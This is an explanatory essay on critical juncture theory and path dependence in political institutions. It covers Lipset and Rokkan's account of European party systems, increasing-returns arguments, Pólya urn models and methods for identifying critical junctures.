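# Critical junctures and path dependence in political institutions

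## What are critical junctures and path dependence?

Critical juncture theory is an account of how political institutions come to differ and why the differences last. According to the theory, institutions take shape in short periods when choices are unusually open, and what people choose in those periods becomes hard to change. Scholars have used it to explain, for example, why some states are weak and others strong, or why racial segregation was law in some countries but not others. Most of this work belongs to historical institutionalism, the school of political science that explains institutions by the timing and order of past events.

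An institution here means a lasting set of rules, formal or informal, that structures political action. Constitutions and welfare programmes are institutions. A party system is also an institution, even though no parliament enacted it, because it can constrain politicians about as firmly as a statute. In a country with five established parties, for example, an ambitious politician has to join one of them or accept a slim chance of office.

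Path dependence is a process in which earlier events change which later outcomes are likely, and the change becomes harder to reverse over time. Two countries that start out much alike can end up far apart because of one early difference. Switching paths often gets harder because each step along a path increases the benefit of further steps, a pattern economists call increasing returns.

A critical juncture is a relatively short period in which actors' choices are much more likely than usual to affect a lasting outcome. The economic, social and political circumstances beforehand are its antecedent conditions, and the lasting institutional result is its legacy. The period need only be short relative to that legacy, so a juncture can last thirty years if its legacy lasts three hundred. Not everyone puts open choice at the centre of the definition. Collier and Collier (1991), in *Critical Junctures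 and Historical Legacies*, described critical junctures as periods of significant change that typically take distinct forms in different countries and are hypothesized to leave distinct legacies. Their definition leaves open how free actors were to choose otherwise. There is more agreement that a critical juncture must leave a legacy, a rule that Collier and Munck (2017), in *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges*, state as "no legacy, no critical juncture."

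### Europe's frozen party systems

The founding example concerns political parties. In the mid-1960s, most voters in Western Europe chose among parties older than they were. Many of these parties dated from the end of the First World War or before, and had survived fascism, a second world war and deep changes in how people lived and worked. In *Cleavage Structures, Party Systems, and Voter Alignments*, Lipset and Rokkan (1967) tried to explain where these parties came from and why they differed so much between countries.

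They started from the cleavage, a deep and lasting division in society that sets large groups against each other in politics, and identified four. Two came from what they called the National Revolution, the building of centralised nation-states with a single official culture. It set the centre of each country against its outlying regions and minorities, and the state against the Church. The other two came from the Industrial Revolution, which set landed interests against urban business, and workers against employers.

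Countries differed because they settled these conflicts differently, and the decisive settlements came at three moments. During the Reformation, the conflict was over who would control the churches within the national territory. After the French Revolution of 1789, it was over mass schooling. In the early phases of industrialisation, it was between landed interests and the rising commercial and industrial leaders of the towns, and much depended on which side the nation-building elite allied with. Lipset and Rokkan treated each moment as a choice between two options, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns of alliance and opposition.

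Conflicts over schooling show how the outcome of one critical juncture limited the options at the next. In Lutheran countries the Reformation had made the established church an agent of the state, so it had no reason to resist when the state enforced elementary education. In Catholic and religiously mixed countries the Church still claimed the right to educate children in the faith. Compulsory schooling under secular control set off waves of protest there, which gave rise to nationwide parties of religious defence. Whether a country had a large Catholic party in 1920 therefore depended in good part on how the Reformation had been settled there some three centuries earlier.

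The conflict over land divided Europe along other lines. Nordic farmers, who resented the officials and merchants of the towns, formed agrarian parties that refused to ally with the business-minded Conservatives even after labour parties became dominant. In Britain, Lipset and Rokkan argued, the interests of rural and urban property owners gradually merged, and the Conservatives could build alliances broad enough to hold off Labour. The cleavage between workers and employers, by contrast, produced working-class parties everywhere and so made party systems more alike. Lipset and Rokkan considered adding the Russian Revolution of 1917, which split labour movements into communist and socialist wings, as a fourth juncture for this cleavage, but they thought it had deepened old divisions in the working class without creating a new cleavage.

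The scheme fits some countries better than others, as they admitted. Switzerland and the Netherlands are in the same category because both had Protestant leaders, a strong Catholic minority and dominant cities. Both should have ended up with separate Protestant and Catholic oppositions to the nation-builders, but only the Netherlands did.

Lipset and Rokkan described a "freezing" of the main party alternatives by the 1920s, after the great extensions of the suffrage. In their view, the party systems of the 1960s still reflected the cleavages of the 1920s, "with few but significant exceptions". They could only partly explain how parties lasted so long. Parties that built mass organisations before the final extension of the vote signed up most of the available supporters, leaving few for latecomers to recruit. New parties had more room where conservatives had relied on local standing and neglected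 organisation, as in France.

Established parties also have a large say in the electoral rules. In Norway, the governing Left introduced a two-ballot system in 1906 that made it harder for newcomers to win seats. By 1915, the Labour party had 32 per cent of the votes but barely 15 per cent of the seats. The Left accepted proportional representation, which matches seats to votes, only in 1921, when it feared it would decline rapidly if Labour kept advancing.

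In *Lipset and Rokkan meet data*, Emanuele and Marino (2025) tested the well-known freezing claim on 353 elections in 17 West European countries between 1870 and 1967, and judged the evidence inconclusive. They scored each cleavage from 0 to 100. The score rises with the vote share of the parties on the challenging side (regional, religious, agrarian or working-class) and falls when many voters switch sides between elections. If the cleavages froze, the scores of the 1960s should match those of the 1920s. Three of the four roughly did, but the class score had risen by almost 13 points. Steady averages also hid opposite changes in different countries. The regional cleavage strengthened in Italy and the United Kingdom and weakened in Finland and Germany.

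Their test does not quite measure what Lipset and Rokkan claimed, though. Lipset and Rokkan were writing about the parties voters could choose from as well as the strength of each cleavage, and a labour party can gain votes for forty years while its opponents stay the same. Lybeck (1985), in *Is the Lipset-Rokkan Hypothesis Testable?*, had already concluded that nobody could test the hypothesis in its original form. The hypothesis allows for "few but significant" exceptions, so many different results could be consistent with it.

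After 1967 the party systems began to change visibly. Hooghe and Marks (2024), in *How does the education cleavage stack up against classic cleavages*, recount that many observers, including Lipset, came to think that European voters were losing their ties to parties altogether. Bornschier, Haffert and colleagues, in *Cleavage Formation in the 21st Century*, take a middle position: party systems have become more volatile and fragmented, but they still rest on basic social divisions, as one can see by following ideological blocs instead of single parties. These changes weaken the description of party systems as "frozen" more than they weaken the general model. The model requires a legacy to last for a substantial period, not for ever, and four decades that included a world war meet that requirement.

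### What creates an institution and what maintains it

Lipset and Rokkan described the persistence of parties better than they explained it. A year later the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, in *Constructing Social Theories* (1968), supplied a missing piece of logic: the cause that creates an institution need not be the cause that maintains it. Write X for the original cause, Y for the institution, and D for some condition that supports the institution. The sequence then runs:

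X → Y → D → Y → D → Y → …

X acts once, at the start, to bring about Y. Y then produces D, and D sustains Y, which produces more D. The loop continues as long as Y keeps producing D and D keeps sustaining Y, whether or not X still exists.

The Catholic parties illustrate this. X was the nineteenth-century quarrel over schools, and Y was the party that came out of it. D was the Catholic trade unions, youth movements, sports clubs and newspapers that grew up alongside the party and kept its supporters away from outside influence. Once these existed, the party could win elections even when schools were no longer in dispute. The issues of 1960 therefore don't explain most of the party's strength at that time.

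Stinchcombe contrasted historical causes of this kind with constant causes, which produce the same effect anew each year. Collier and Munck give an example from Latin America, where workers in isolated mines and oilfields were often quick to strike. If a country's unions stay militant for decades, their militancy may be a legacy of how the state first dealt with organised labour. But the mines were isolated the whole time, and that alone may have made each generation of workers militant. Stability alone is therefore weak evidence of path dependence. One has to show that the institution outlived its original cause and that nothing else kept producing it.

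A loop does not guarantee permanence either. Collier and Munck cite the sociologist Stanley Lieberson's point that even when each turn of the loop is very likely to succeed, the chance that all of them succeed falls quickly as the number of turns grows. If a party had a 95 per cent chance of keeping its support intact through any one election, its chance of doing so through twenty in a row would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent.

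### The five steps

Collier and Collier combined these ideas into a sequence that most later work follows in some form. They developed it to compare eight Latin American countries in the period when each state first made a sustained attempt to support and shape an organised labour movement. The sequence fits the European parties equally well. The table applies its five steps to the Netherlands, using Lipset and Rokkan's account of Dutch history.

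| Step | Meaning | The Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Antecedent conditions | The circumstances before the juncture opens | A Protestant leadership and a large Catholic minority, both inherited from the Reformation |
| Cleavage or shock | The division or event that sets the juncture off | Liberal nation-builders against the churches, over centralisation and schooling |
| Critical juncture | The episode of major institutional innovation | Orthodox Protestants and Catholics organise separately against the Liberals |
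| Aftermath | The time in which the legacy takes shape | The vote widens, and each camp builds its own associations and media |
| Legacy | The lasting result | Three separate "columns" of society, Catholic, orthodox Protestant and secular, still in place in the 1960s |

The legacy of one juncture can become an antecedent condition of the next, as the Reformation settlement did for the conflict over schools.

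The second step, the shock, is easy to confuse with the third, the juncture itself. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a shock. If the political scientist Sidney Tarrow is right that a juncture followed, it was the burst of innovation in the American legal system afterwards. Some shocks lead to no juncture, or at least not to the one under study. Collier and Collier found that the Great Depression did not directly contribute to the labour politics they were explaining.

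The aftermath of a critical juncture is easy to overlook, but in Latin America it was often the most turbulent period. Where a government had mobilised workers and moved to the left, an authoritarian turn to the right might follow, and then a return towards the centre. An observer who looked no further than the first reaction would have mistaken a passing phase for the legacy.

### Brief openings or small steps

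In their *Introduction* to a later volume on the subject, Collier and Munck (2022) point out that the field borrowed much of its vocabulary. The economists Paul David and Brian Arthur developed the ideas of path dependence and lock-in (a large and lasting reduction in the range of likely outcomes) in the 1980s, and Douglass North applied path dependence to institutions in 1990. Stephen Krasner helped bring punctuated equilibrium into political science from evolutionary biology, where Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould had proposed in 1972 that species stay much the same for long stretches and change in bursts.

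Critics object to this image of long calm and sudden change. Thelen (1999), in *Historical Institutionalism in Comparative Politics*, argued against studying the stability of institutions separately from their change. She and others have since argued that people contest institutions in quiet times too, and that small adjustments can add up to a transformation as large as any that a crisis brings. If they are right, researchers who look only at the dramatic moments will miss much of what changed.

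Defenders of the framework reply that they never meant it as a general theory of change. Collier and Munck treat a critical juncture as one kind of change among several, and think it is more useful to work out when institutions change in bursts and when they change gradually. This is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much of political history each kind of change accounts for.

The European party data show how hard it can be to tell sudden change from gradual change. The class cleavage kept strengthening after it had supposedly frozen, which seems to support the critics, but the rise was uneven. In Emanuele and Marino's figures, the class score was about 3 points above its 1920s level in the 1930s and about 12.5 points above it in the 1940s, and then it hardly moved for two decades. The rise could have been a sudden shift around the Second World War or a steep climb over ten or fifteen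 years, and averages by decade are too coarse to show which.

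## Why do some institutions become harder to change as time passes?

Stinchcombe's loop explains how an institution can outlast the cause that created it, but not why it becomes harder to change with age. A loop that merely repeated itself would be as easy to break after fifty years as after five. Resistance grows only if each turn of the loop leaves the institution better supported than before, or its rivals worse off, as happens under increasing returns. The best-known account of increasing returns in politics is the political scientist Paul Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000).

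With increasing returns, one person's step along a path makes the next person more likely to take it too. Oil prices show the opposite pattern. When the price jumps, people burn less oil and companies look for more, and both responses push the price back down. Economists traditionally assumed that markets work this second way, so that each one settles at a single predictable point. Whether people stay on a path depends on how rewarding it is compared with the alternatives, so an institution can become harder to leave even if it gets no better, as long as the alternatives get worse.

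Some scholars use "path dependence" more broadly, for any case in which earlier events affect later ones, even by provoking a backlash. Pierson objects that the term then means little more than "history matters". *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence* would reserve the term for processes that are self-reinforcing and endogenous, meaning they come from within the institution.

### An urn with two balls

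The usual model of increasing returns is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, a ball is drawn at random and returned along with another ball of the same colour.

The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the next draw will be red with probability 2/3. After a second red the probability is 3/4, and after a third it is 4/5.

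One can calculate how much each draw matters. At any moment, the expected share of red in the long run equals the share of red in the urn now. Just before draw n the urn holds n + 1 balls. If r of them are red, a red draw makes the share (r + 1)/(n + 2), and a blue draw makes it r/(n + 2). The colour of draw n therefore shifts the expected long-run share by

(r + 1)/(n + 2) − r/(n + 2) = 1/(n + 2).

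On the first draw, red raises the expected share of red to 2/3 and blue lowers it to 1/3, a difference of 1/3. On the hundredth draw, the difference is 1/102, or about one percentage point.

Late draws hardly change the share of red, so it settles down, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. If a thousand people each filled a very large urn, about a hundred would end up with between 45 and 55 per cent red, and about two hundred would have more than 90 per cent of one colour. With coin tosses, by contrast, later tosses dilute an early run of heads, and everyone who tosses long enough ends up with close to half heads.

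Reversal also becomes less likely as the urn fills. An urn with 6 red balls out of 10 has a 51 per cent chance of returning to equal numbers at some point. An urn with 60 red balls out of 100 has the same proportions, but its chance is only about 4 per cent.

The Pólya urn is a poor model of institutions in that it can settle at a mixture of colours, while a country does not settle at a mixture of monarchy and republic. The urn can do so because its feedback is exactly proportional, so a colour with two thirds of the balls gets two thirds of the draws. Stronger feedback drives the urn to one colour. If the odds depend on the squares of the numbers, for example, two red balls against one blue give odds of 4 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, and three against one give 9 to 1. One colour then always takes over, and in 54 per cent of runs the first colour drawn is the only one that ever comes up. Pierson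 notes that proportional feedback is a special case, and he thinks that models with only two possible end states are probably closer to most path-dependent processes in society.

### Where the feedback comes from

In the urn, the rules of the game create the feedback. Arthur, who studied competing technologies, identified four sources of such feedback in practice. Douglass North later argued that all four also apply to institutions. A political party illustrates how they apply.

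One reason is set-up costs. A new party has to find candidates, members and money before it wins a single seat, while an established party has already done most of this work and only has to keep going. Another reason is that organisers get better at campaigning under the existing rules, and much of what they learn would be of little use under different ones.

Arthur's third source is coordination, where an option becomes more useful as more people choose it. A vote for a party with 30 per cent support is more likely to help elect somebody than a vote for a party with 1 per cent. The fourth source, adaptive expectations, is closely related. People try to back the likely winner, which helps it win. An ambitious candidate who expects a party to collapse will join another, which hastens the collapse.

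North added that institutions reinforce one another. Organisations form to take advantage of the existing rules, then lead to further rules that suit them. He observed that if the rules reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates. Path dependence may therefore be stronger in a set of connected institutions than in any one of them, and a reformer who changes a single rule may find that the surrounding rules and organisations still fit the old one.

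### Why politics is especially prone to increasing returns

Pierson argued that increasing returns should be at least as common in politics as in the economy for four reasons, one of which is that politics depends on collective action. A person can sell a good product without waiting for others to act, but passing a new law requires the support of many people. They can enjoy the law whether or not they helped pass it, so they are tempted to leave the work to others. Political contests also tend to have a single winner, and coming second may bring no benefit. People therefore commit only when they expect enough others to do the same, which favours existing groups.

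As evidence, Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's study of the 58 voluntary associations that had ever enrolled more than 1 per cent of the American population (half that for single-sex associations). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the threshold for at least five decades, and 10 were still above it at the end of the twentieth century. That is a long time for voluntary groups to last. But the study included only associations that had already become very large, so it cannot show how often groups in general survive, and even among these 40, 30 eventually fell below the threshold.

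Institutions also become harder to change because politics is dense with formal rules, and people adapt to rules they cannot escape. An employee with a bad boss can look for another job, but a citizen who dislikes a law has to obey it or leave the country. People train for the professions that the rules create and form relationships and political identities around the rules, so they have something to lose if the rules change.

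Pierson's third reason, which is not on Arthur's list, is that people who hold political authority can use it to change the rules in their own favour, and the new rules give them more power to do so again. A small advantage can grow until the weaker side no longer expects to win and gives up, which ends open conflict. An observer who arrives after that may wrongly conclude that the weaker side consents. John Gaventa described a process like this in an Appalachian valley.

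The last reason is that politics is hard to understand. A firm can judge its performance by its profits, but no single number measures how well a constitution is working. Results may take decades to appear, and they have many causes. People therefore rely on their existing beliefs about politics. They accept facts that fit those beliefs and tend to discount the rest, so the beliefs can become as path dependent as the institutions themselves.

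### Why political mistakes tend to last

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued, against Arthur and David, that a bad arrangement need not last if somebody can profit from replacing it. If a technology is worse at first but better in the long run, investors who expect later profits will support it through the early years, and patents will let them keep the gains. Markets should therefore rarely get stuck with an inferior option that people could have avoided.

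Pierson thinks this argument has merit for some markets but little force for institutions. Nobody can patent a constitution or raise venture capital to build an honest civil service. Competition is also weaker, because a badly run ministry has no rival that could take over its work. Pierson grants that elections are competitive, but they replace officeholders far more often than they change the rules of office.

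Even politicians who recognise a mistake may have little reason to correct it. The drawbacks of changing course come at once, while most of the benefits arrive after the politicians have left office. In 1981 an adviser asked David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, to deal with the long-term finances of Social Security, the American public pension scheme. Stockman did not want to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010.

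The people who design institutions also deliberately make them hard to change. Some want to bind their successors. A party that expects to lose power may prefer an agency no politician controls to one its opponents will control. Others want to bind themselves. A monarch who gives parliament control over taxation can no longer take his subjects' wealth at will, so they invest more and the economy grows faster. In both cases, the designers accept that errors will be harder to correct because they want to make a promise believable.

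Pierson makes a good case that political correction is weaker than market correction, although he does not measure how much weaker. But governments, unlike markets, can order everybody to switch at the same time. Pierson mentions Britain's move to metric measures, but regards it as a modest exception because switching was cheap and the main difficulty was getting everyone to move together. If so, governments can overcome coordination effects more easily than the other sources of increasing returns. An order to switch is much less effective when people would lose costly investments or a powerful group benefits from the old rule.

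### Four reasons people keep an institution

In *Path dependence in historical sociology* (2000), James Mahoney distinguished four explanations of why institutions persist. Each implies a different way for an institution to end.

| Explanation | Why the institution persists | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | People judge that changing it would cost them more than they would gain | Competition or learning alters the costs and benefits |
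| Function | It meets a need of the larger system to which it belongs | An outside shock changes what the system needs |
| Power | An elite that benefits from it defends it | The elite weakens, or the groups beneath it grow stronger |
| Legitimacy | People believe that it is right or appropriate | Their beliefs about what is right change |

Arthur's four sources mostly belong under utility, since they explain why people who are free to leave an arrangement choose to stay. Power can preserve an institution that most people would rather abandon. For example, Norway's Left gave up the two-ballot system only when Labour's growth threatened the Left itself. That threat is enough to explain the decision, without any change in the public's idea of a fair election.

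Legitimacy works through precedent. An early decision sets the standard for judging later ones, and each decision that follows the standard makes it seem more natural. Functional explanations are harder to defend, because a system's need for something does not by itself cause anyone to provide it. Pierson warns against assuming that an institution arose because it was useful, since it may have begun by accident and persisted through increasing returns.

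Telling these explanations apart matters most for predicting when an institution will fall. Suppose an unelected upper house has survived for a century. If it has lasted because reform never seemed worth the trouble, one damaging deadlock might end it. If landowners have been protecting it, the same deadlock may change nothing until they lose their influence. Several explanations can also be true at once, and then removing one support may not be enough. The political scientist Zeki Sarigil would add habit, arguing that people often follow a rule without weighing its drawbacks or asking whether it is right.

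### When constraints do the work

Path dependence has so far been explained by increasing returns, but Scott Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, used variants of the Pólya urn to show that either can occur without the other.

Increasing returns are not enough to create path dependence. In one example, an urn starts with one red ball and two blue. Drawing red adds one ball of each colour, which raises the chance of red from 1/3 to 2/5 after the first draw. Drawing blue adds only blue balls, starting with two in the first round and doubling each round. Both colours have increasing returns because each becomes more likely after it is drawn, yet blue always takes over in the end, whatever the early draws. Page thinks early cars were probably a similar case. Petrol, steam and electric cars all had increasing returns, and electric cars outsold petrol ones at first. But most Americans lived in the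 countryside, and drivers could carry petrol in a can to places without electricity. He guesses that petrol would have won almost every time if history had been rerun.

Increasing returns are not necessary for path dependence either. Suppose an urn holds one red, one maroon, one green and one brown ball. Drawing red adds a maroon ball and drawing maroon adds a red one, while green and brown add each other in the same way. Drawing a colour never adds a ball of that colour, so after a red draw the chance of red falls from 1/4 to 1/5. But the two pairs, red with maroon and green with brown, behave exactly like the two colours in the Pólya urn, and the combined share of red and maroon can settle anywhere between 0 and 1. Institutions that support one another could keep a country on its path in this way, even if none of them had increasing returns of its own.

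Page argued that negative externalities, the costs that one choice imposes on other options, often matter more than increasing returns. In one of his examples, five buyers can choose between two kinds of typewriter at $5 each, and may buy both. Each kind is initially worth $2 to buyer 1, $4 to buyer 2, and so on up to $10 for buyer 5. Each sale makes that kind worth $2 more to everybody. Buyers 3, 4 and 5 are willing to buy from the start, their purchases bring in the other two, and eventually all five own both kinds, whatever the order of the sales.

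Suppose instead that each sale makes the *other* kind worth $2 less. If buyers 3, 4 and 5 get the first kind before anyone offers them the second, the second is worth at most 10 − 6 = $4 to anybody, and nobody buys it. If buyer 5 starts with the first kind and buyer 4 with the second, each kind is worth only $4 to buyer 3, who buys neither. The order of the sales affects the outcome, although no sale makes its own kind more valuable.

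Page applies the same reasoning to American health insurance, drawing on Jacob Hacker's work. During the Second World War the government stopped firms from raising wages but let them improve benefits, so firms competed for workers by offering health insurance. Medical care then developed in a form that suited employers' plans and made individual plans less attractive. Increasing returns played a part, but so did the ban on raising wages and the damage to individual plans.

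The disagreement with Pierson is partly about words. He defined increasing returns relative to other options, so damage to a rival option counts as an increase. Page's version is still more useful to researchers because it draws attention to what an institution has ruled out as well as the benefits it brings. It also fits politics well, since a country has only one constitution at a time and a president who uses political capital on one reform has less for the next.

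Page also asked what about the past matters. For example, jurors might announce their votes one after another. If each juror is swayed only by how many have said "guilty" so far, the outcome depends on the *set* of earlier votes. If who spoke first also matters, the outcome depends on their *order*. Page reserves "path dependence" for processes in which order can matter. If everyone follows the first three jurors whenever those three agree, only *early* events count.

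By this standard the Pólya urn is not path dependent. Three red draws followed by a blue one leave the same balls in the urn as a blue draw followed by three reds, and the two sequences are equally likely. The first draw still shifts the expected share by 1/3, compared with 1/102 for the hundredth, but only because it changes the odds of all the draws that follow. Once the colours of all hundred draws are known, each red draw counts equally towards the final share.

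The order of events matters in its own right only if an event's effects grow or fade with time. This could happen if other institutions build up around an institution as it ages.

Page's warning about the long run is probably the most useful one for historians. In another of his urn models, each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour. Every draw changes the odds of the next, but the urn always ends up half red and half blue. So evidence that one decision influenced the next does not show that two countries have diverged permanently.

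### Rulers and drivers

All these urn models leave out power, since the balls have no strategies and none starts with more resources than another. Ebbinghaus (2005) makes this criticism in *Can Path Dependence Explain Institutional Change?* and distinguishes two images of a path. One is a trail across a field, which forms because many people happen to walk the same way. The other is a fork in the road, where someone has to choose. He thinks the urn models describe the trail, and that the fork is a better guide to how institutions change.

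*The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen 2007) illustrates the problem with one of Arthur's examples. Arthur imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. At first, some drive on the left and others on the right. Then small accidents, such as a dog running into the road, lead more drivers to use one side, and soon everyone uses that side because everyone else does.

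In Europe, by contrast, drivers' small choices had little to do with which side of the road became standard. Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, after some years of uncertainty, and Napoleon's conquests then spread the French standard to Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Germany and other countries. Capoccia and Kelemen conclude that students of critical junctures should look mainly at the decisions of influential people, such as political leaders and judges, and at how they steered events while the outcome was still open.

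Their objection concerns how the rule began more than why it lasted. All these countries still drive on the right, two centuries after Napoleon's empire collapsed. Although power created the rule, coordination was enough to maintain it, because a driver who ignored it would soon crash.

The urn model can also include a ruler, who adds balls without waiting for a draw. Suppose an urn holds 50 red balls and 50 blue, and the ruler adds 900 red ones, making the urn 95 per cent red. A rival who acts immediately can restore the balance by adding 900 blue balls. If the rival waits until the urn has grown to 10,000 balls, still 95 per cent red, restoring the balance will take 9,000 blue balls.

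## How can one tell that a period was a critical juncture?

If an institution is much easier to change at some times than at others, historians need a way to tell those times apart. Otherwise they could call any war, revolution or close election a critical juncture. Capoccia and Kelemen define a critical juncture as a short period in which choices are unusually consequential, and researchers can check both parts of that definition against evidence.

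Both parts of the definition are comparisons. The period has to be short only relative to its legacy, and the "substantially heightened probability" that choices will affect the outcome is relative to the times before and after. If choices matter just as much afterward, the juncture has not ended, and if they mattered just as much before, it never began. If politicians rewrite their country's constitution every few years, their choices matter all the time and no single period stands out.

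The period's length in years also matters. Constraints rarely stay loose for long, because old interests regroup and new ones form around the first decisions. Capoccia and Kelemen therefore suggest that a different model of change may suit very long periods better.

### A juncture for which institution?

A period can be a critical juncture only for a particular institution. A revolution may replace the monarchy but leave the courts unchanged, and a party system can change fundamentally while the rest of the state remains stable.

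Capoccia and Kelemen's German example shows that one must name the outcome precisely to tell whether a period was a critical juncture. In *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power*, the historian Henry Turner reconstructed the month before Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. The outcome depended on about a dozen men, and Turner concluded from the documents that they could have decided otherwise. He thought a return to full democracy was no longer possible by then, but a military regime was. The army could keep public order, many officers disliked Hitler, and the Nazi party was losing votes. If Turner is right, January 1933 was a critical juncture for the kind of dictatorship Germany would have, but the failure of German democracy has to be explained by earlier events.

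### Tipping points

Some sudden changes come at the end of a long build-up. Suppose the law gives rural districts half the seats in a parliament, and over eighty years most of the population moves to the cities. The arrangement gets harder to defend every year, until a week of strikes forces the government to redraw the map. If the government had held out, it would have faced even more pressure the next year. Capoccia and Kelemen call this a tipping point and do not count it as a critical juncture. The probability of the outcome had been rising steadily for decades, so there was no short period in which choices mattered unusually much.

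Historians can disagree about whether an event was a critical juncture or a tipping point. Britain's Reform Act of 1832, which abolished many tiny constituencies and extended the vote, looks like a tipping point if pressure for reform had been mounting since the mid-eighteenth century. As Capoccia recounts in *Critical Junctures*, the political scientist Thomas Ertman argues that it had not, because demand for reform rose in hard times and fell in times of prosperity or national emergency, and earlier peaks had passed without reform. Ertman gives more weight to what a few politicians did between 1827 and 1835, above all Robert Peel and the Duke of Wellington. The disagreement is partly about checkable facts, such as how many petitions for reform Parliament received in each decade.

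### Measuring how critical a juncture was

Capoccia and Kelemen propose two measures for comparing claims that different moments were decisive for the same outcome. The "probability jump" is how much the probability of the outcome rose during the juncture, and it counts for more if the outcome was nearly certain afterwards. The "temporal leverage" is how long the effects lasted, divided by the length of the juncture. A two-year juncture followed by sixty stable years has a leverage of 60/2 = 30. If a ten-year period is judged by an outcome one year later, its leverage is only 1/10, and it doesn't qualify because a juncture has to be shorter than the process it starts.

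One way to combine the yardsticks is

score = (P₂ − P₁) / (1 − ln P₂) × ln(T₂ / T₁).

P₁ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₂ is its probability afterwards. T₁ is the length of the juncture, and T₂ is the time from its end to the outcome. The logarithm (ln) stops events from scoring highly merely because they happened long before the outcome. It is negative when T₂ is smaller than T₁, so a period longer than its effects gets a negative score. Here are some invented cases.

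| Open period | Time to outcome | Leverage | Probability of outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 60 years | 30 | from 0.1 to 0.6 | 1.13 |
| 10 years | 60 years | 6 | from 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.59 |
| 2 years | 60 years | 30 | from 0.9 to 0.95 | 0.16 |
| 10 years | 1 year | 0.1 | from 0.1 to 0.6 | −0.76 |

Because P₁ is the lowest value reached before or during the juncture, a crisis that ends with the old arrangement restored can also score highly.

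Capoccia and Kelemen do not expect historians to calculate such scores, since nobody knows the probabilities. They offer the formula to clarify what historians are disagreeing about. But the formula does not fully capture their definition, which is about whether choices matter, because the score depends only on the probability of the outcome. An epidemic that killed a royal family might raise the chance of a republic from 0.1 to 0.6 without anyone choosing anything, so one has to show separately that people had a choice.

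Capoccia and Kelemen apply the yardsticks to the European Union, whose treaties gradually became something close to a constitution. They choose as the juncture an obscure clause of the 1958 Treaty of Rome, Article 177, which let national courts refer questions about European law to the European Court of Justice. They prefer it to the more obvious candidate, the court's rulings in 1963 and 1964 that individuals could rely on European law in national courts and that European law overrides national law. A low-level German customs official had suggested the clause, and the governments that signed the treaty did not foresee its effects. The clause gave the court a steady flow of cases and gave national judges and private litigants an ally in their disputes at home. Each group's use of the procedure encouraged the others.

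The rulings of 1963 and 1964 were just as necessary to the outcome. But every year the court wanted to extend European law and had cases in which to do so. If it had not ruled in 1963, it might well have ruled a little later. National courts and governments also took until 1979 to accept the rulings fully, which would stretch the supposed juncture to sixteen years.

### What opens a juncture and what decides it

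*What is a Critical Juncture?* (Soifer 2009) distinguishes two kinds of cause that historians often conflate. Permissive conditions loosen the usual constraints, and productive conditions determine which outcome people reach while the constraints are loose, and so make countries diverge. Something must then reinforce the difference after the juncture ends.

In Germany, the Reichstag could no longer produce a majority, which left the choice of chancellor to President Hindenburg and his advisers. This was a permissive condition, and their belief that they could control Hitler was a productive one. People comparing countries often overlook this distinction. A worldwide depression can explain why many governments faced a crisis at the same time, but it cannot by itself explain why only some became dictatorships.

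Productive conditions can be choices or circumstances, and Soifer takes no side on which matters more. The political scientists Dan Slater and Erica Simmons stress circumstances. They use the term "critical antecedents" for differences between countries that predate a shared juncture and combine with events during it to produce different outcomes. One example is the Reformation settlements, which later helped determine where quarrels over schooling produced large religious parties.

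Most conditions that precede a juncture are not critical in this sense. A condition that all the countries shared cannot explain why they diverged, and a difference that did not affect events during the juncture is only background.

### Testing a claim with counterfactuals

Claiming that a choice mattered implies that a different choice would have led to a different outcome. Researchers therefore have to argue about events that never happened, and Capoccia and Kelemen set out rules for such arguments. The alternative should be one that the people involved could have chosen, and ideally one that they discussed and narrowly rejected. It should change as little of the past as possible. Its supposed consequences should follow fairly soon, because over a long period too many other things would also have changed.

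Critical juncture theory is about lasting legacies, but counterfactuals become less reliable the further they extend in time. A researcher can argue with some confidence that a different German chancellor in January 1933 would have meant a different government in 1934, but can say hardly anything about 1960. Counterfactuals can show that a choice was open and that it mattered at first, but showing that the effect lasted requires evidence of the feedback that kept it in place.

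Much of the evidence comes from detailed narratives, in which the researcher records, for each decision in the juncture, who made it, which alternatives they considered and how close they came to choosing one. Minutes and letters may contain as much about the rejected options as about the chosen one. Another country can sometimes serve as the counterfactual, if leaders there faced the same situation and chose differently. But politicians learn from one another. A government that confronted a fascist movement in 1936 knew what had happened in Germany, so the two cases are not independent.

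Statistics can occasionally help identify a critical juncture. Schenoni (2025), in *Beyond Colonialism*, estimated how Paraguay would have developed if it had not lost its war against Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay in 1870. He used the synthetic control method, which builds a stand-in for one country from a weighted average of others that resembled it before the event. Two decades after the war, the stand-in had over 250 more miles of railway than the real Paraguay and collected three times as much revenue. Paraguay lost a large part of its population in the war, so some of this gap may reflect the destruction rather than its institutions.

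### Does the outcome have to be open?

Mahoney makes contingency part of the definition of a critical juncture. He reasons that if earlier conditions had already determined the choice made during it, those conditions are the real explanation for what followed. Slater and Simmons think that earlier conditions often do explain the choice, but that the period can still be decisive because the choice shapes later outcomes.

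The disagreement is partly about what "contingency" means. *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences* distinguishes eight uses of the word. Capoccia and Kelemen mean that people had other realistic options, within limits set by their circumstances. García-Montoya and Mahoney, in *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, mean that the event was unlikely. If it happens in only 20 per cent of the possible versions of history, they call it 80 per cent contingent. An event may be contingent in only one of these senses. A government may freely choose what everybody expected, which fits only the first meaning, while a storm that nobody expected fits only the second because nobody chose it.

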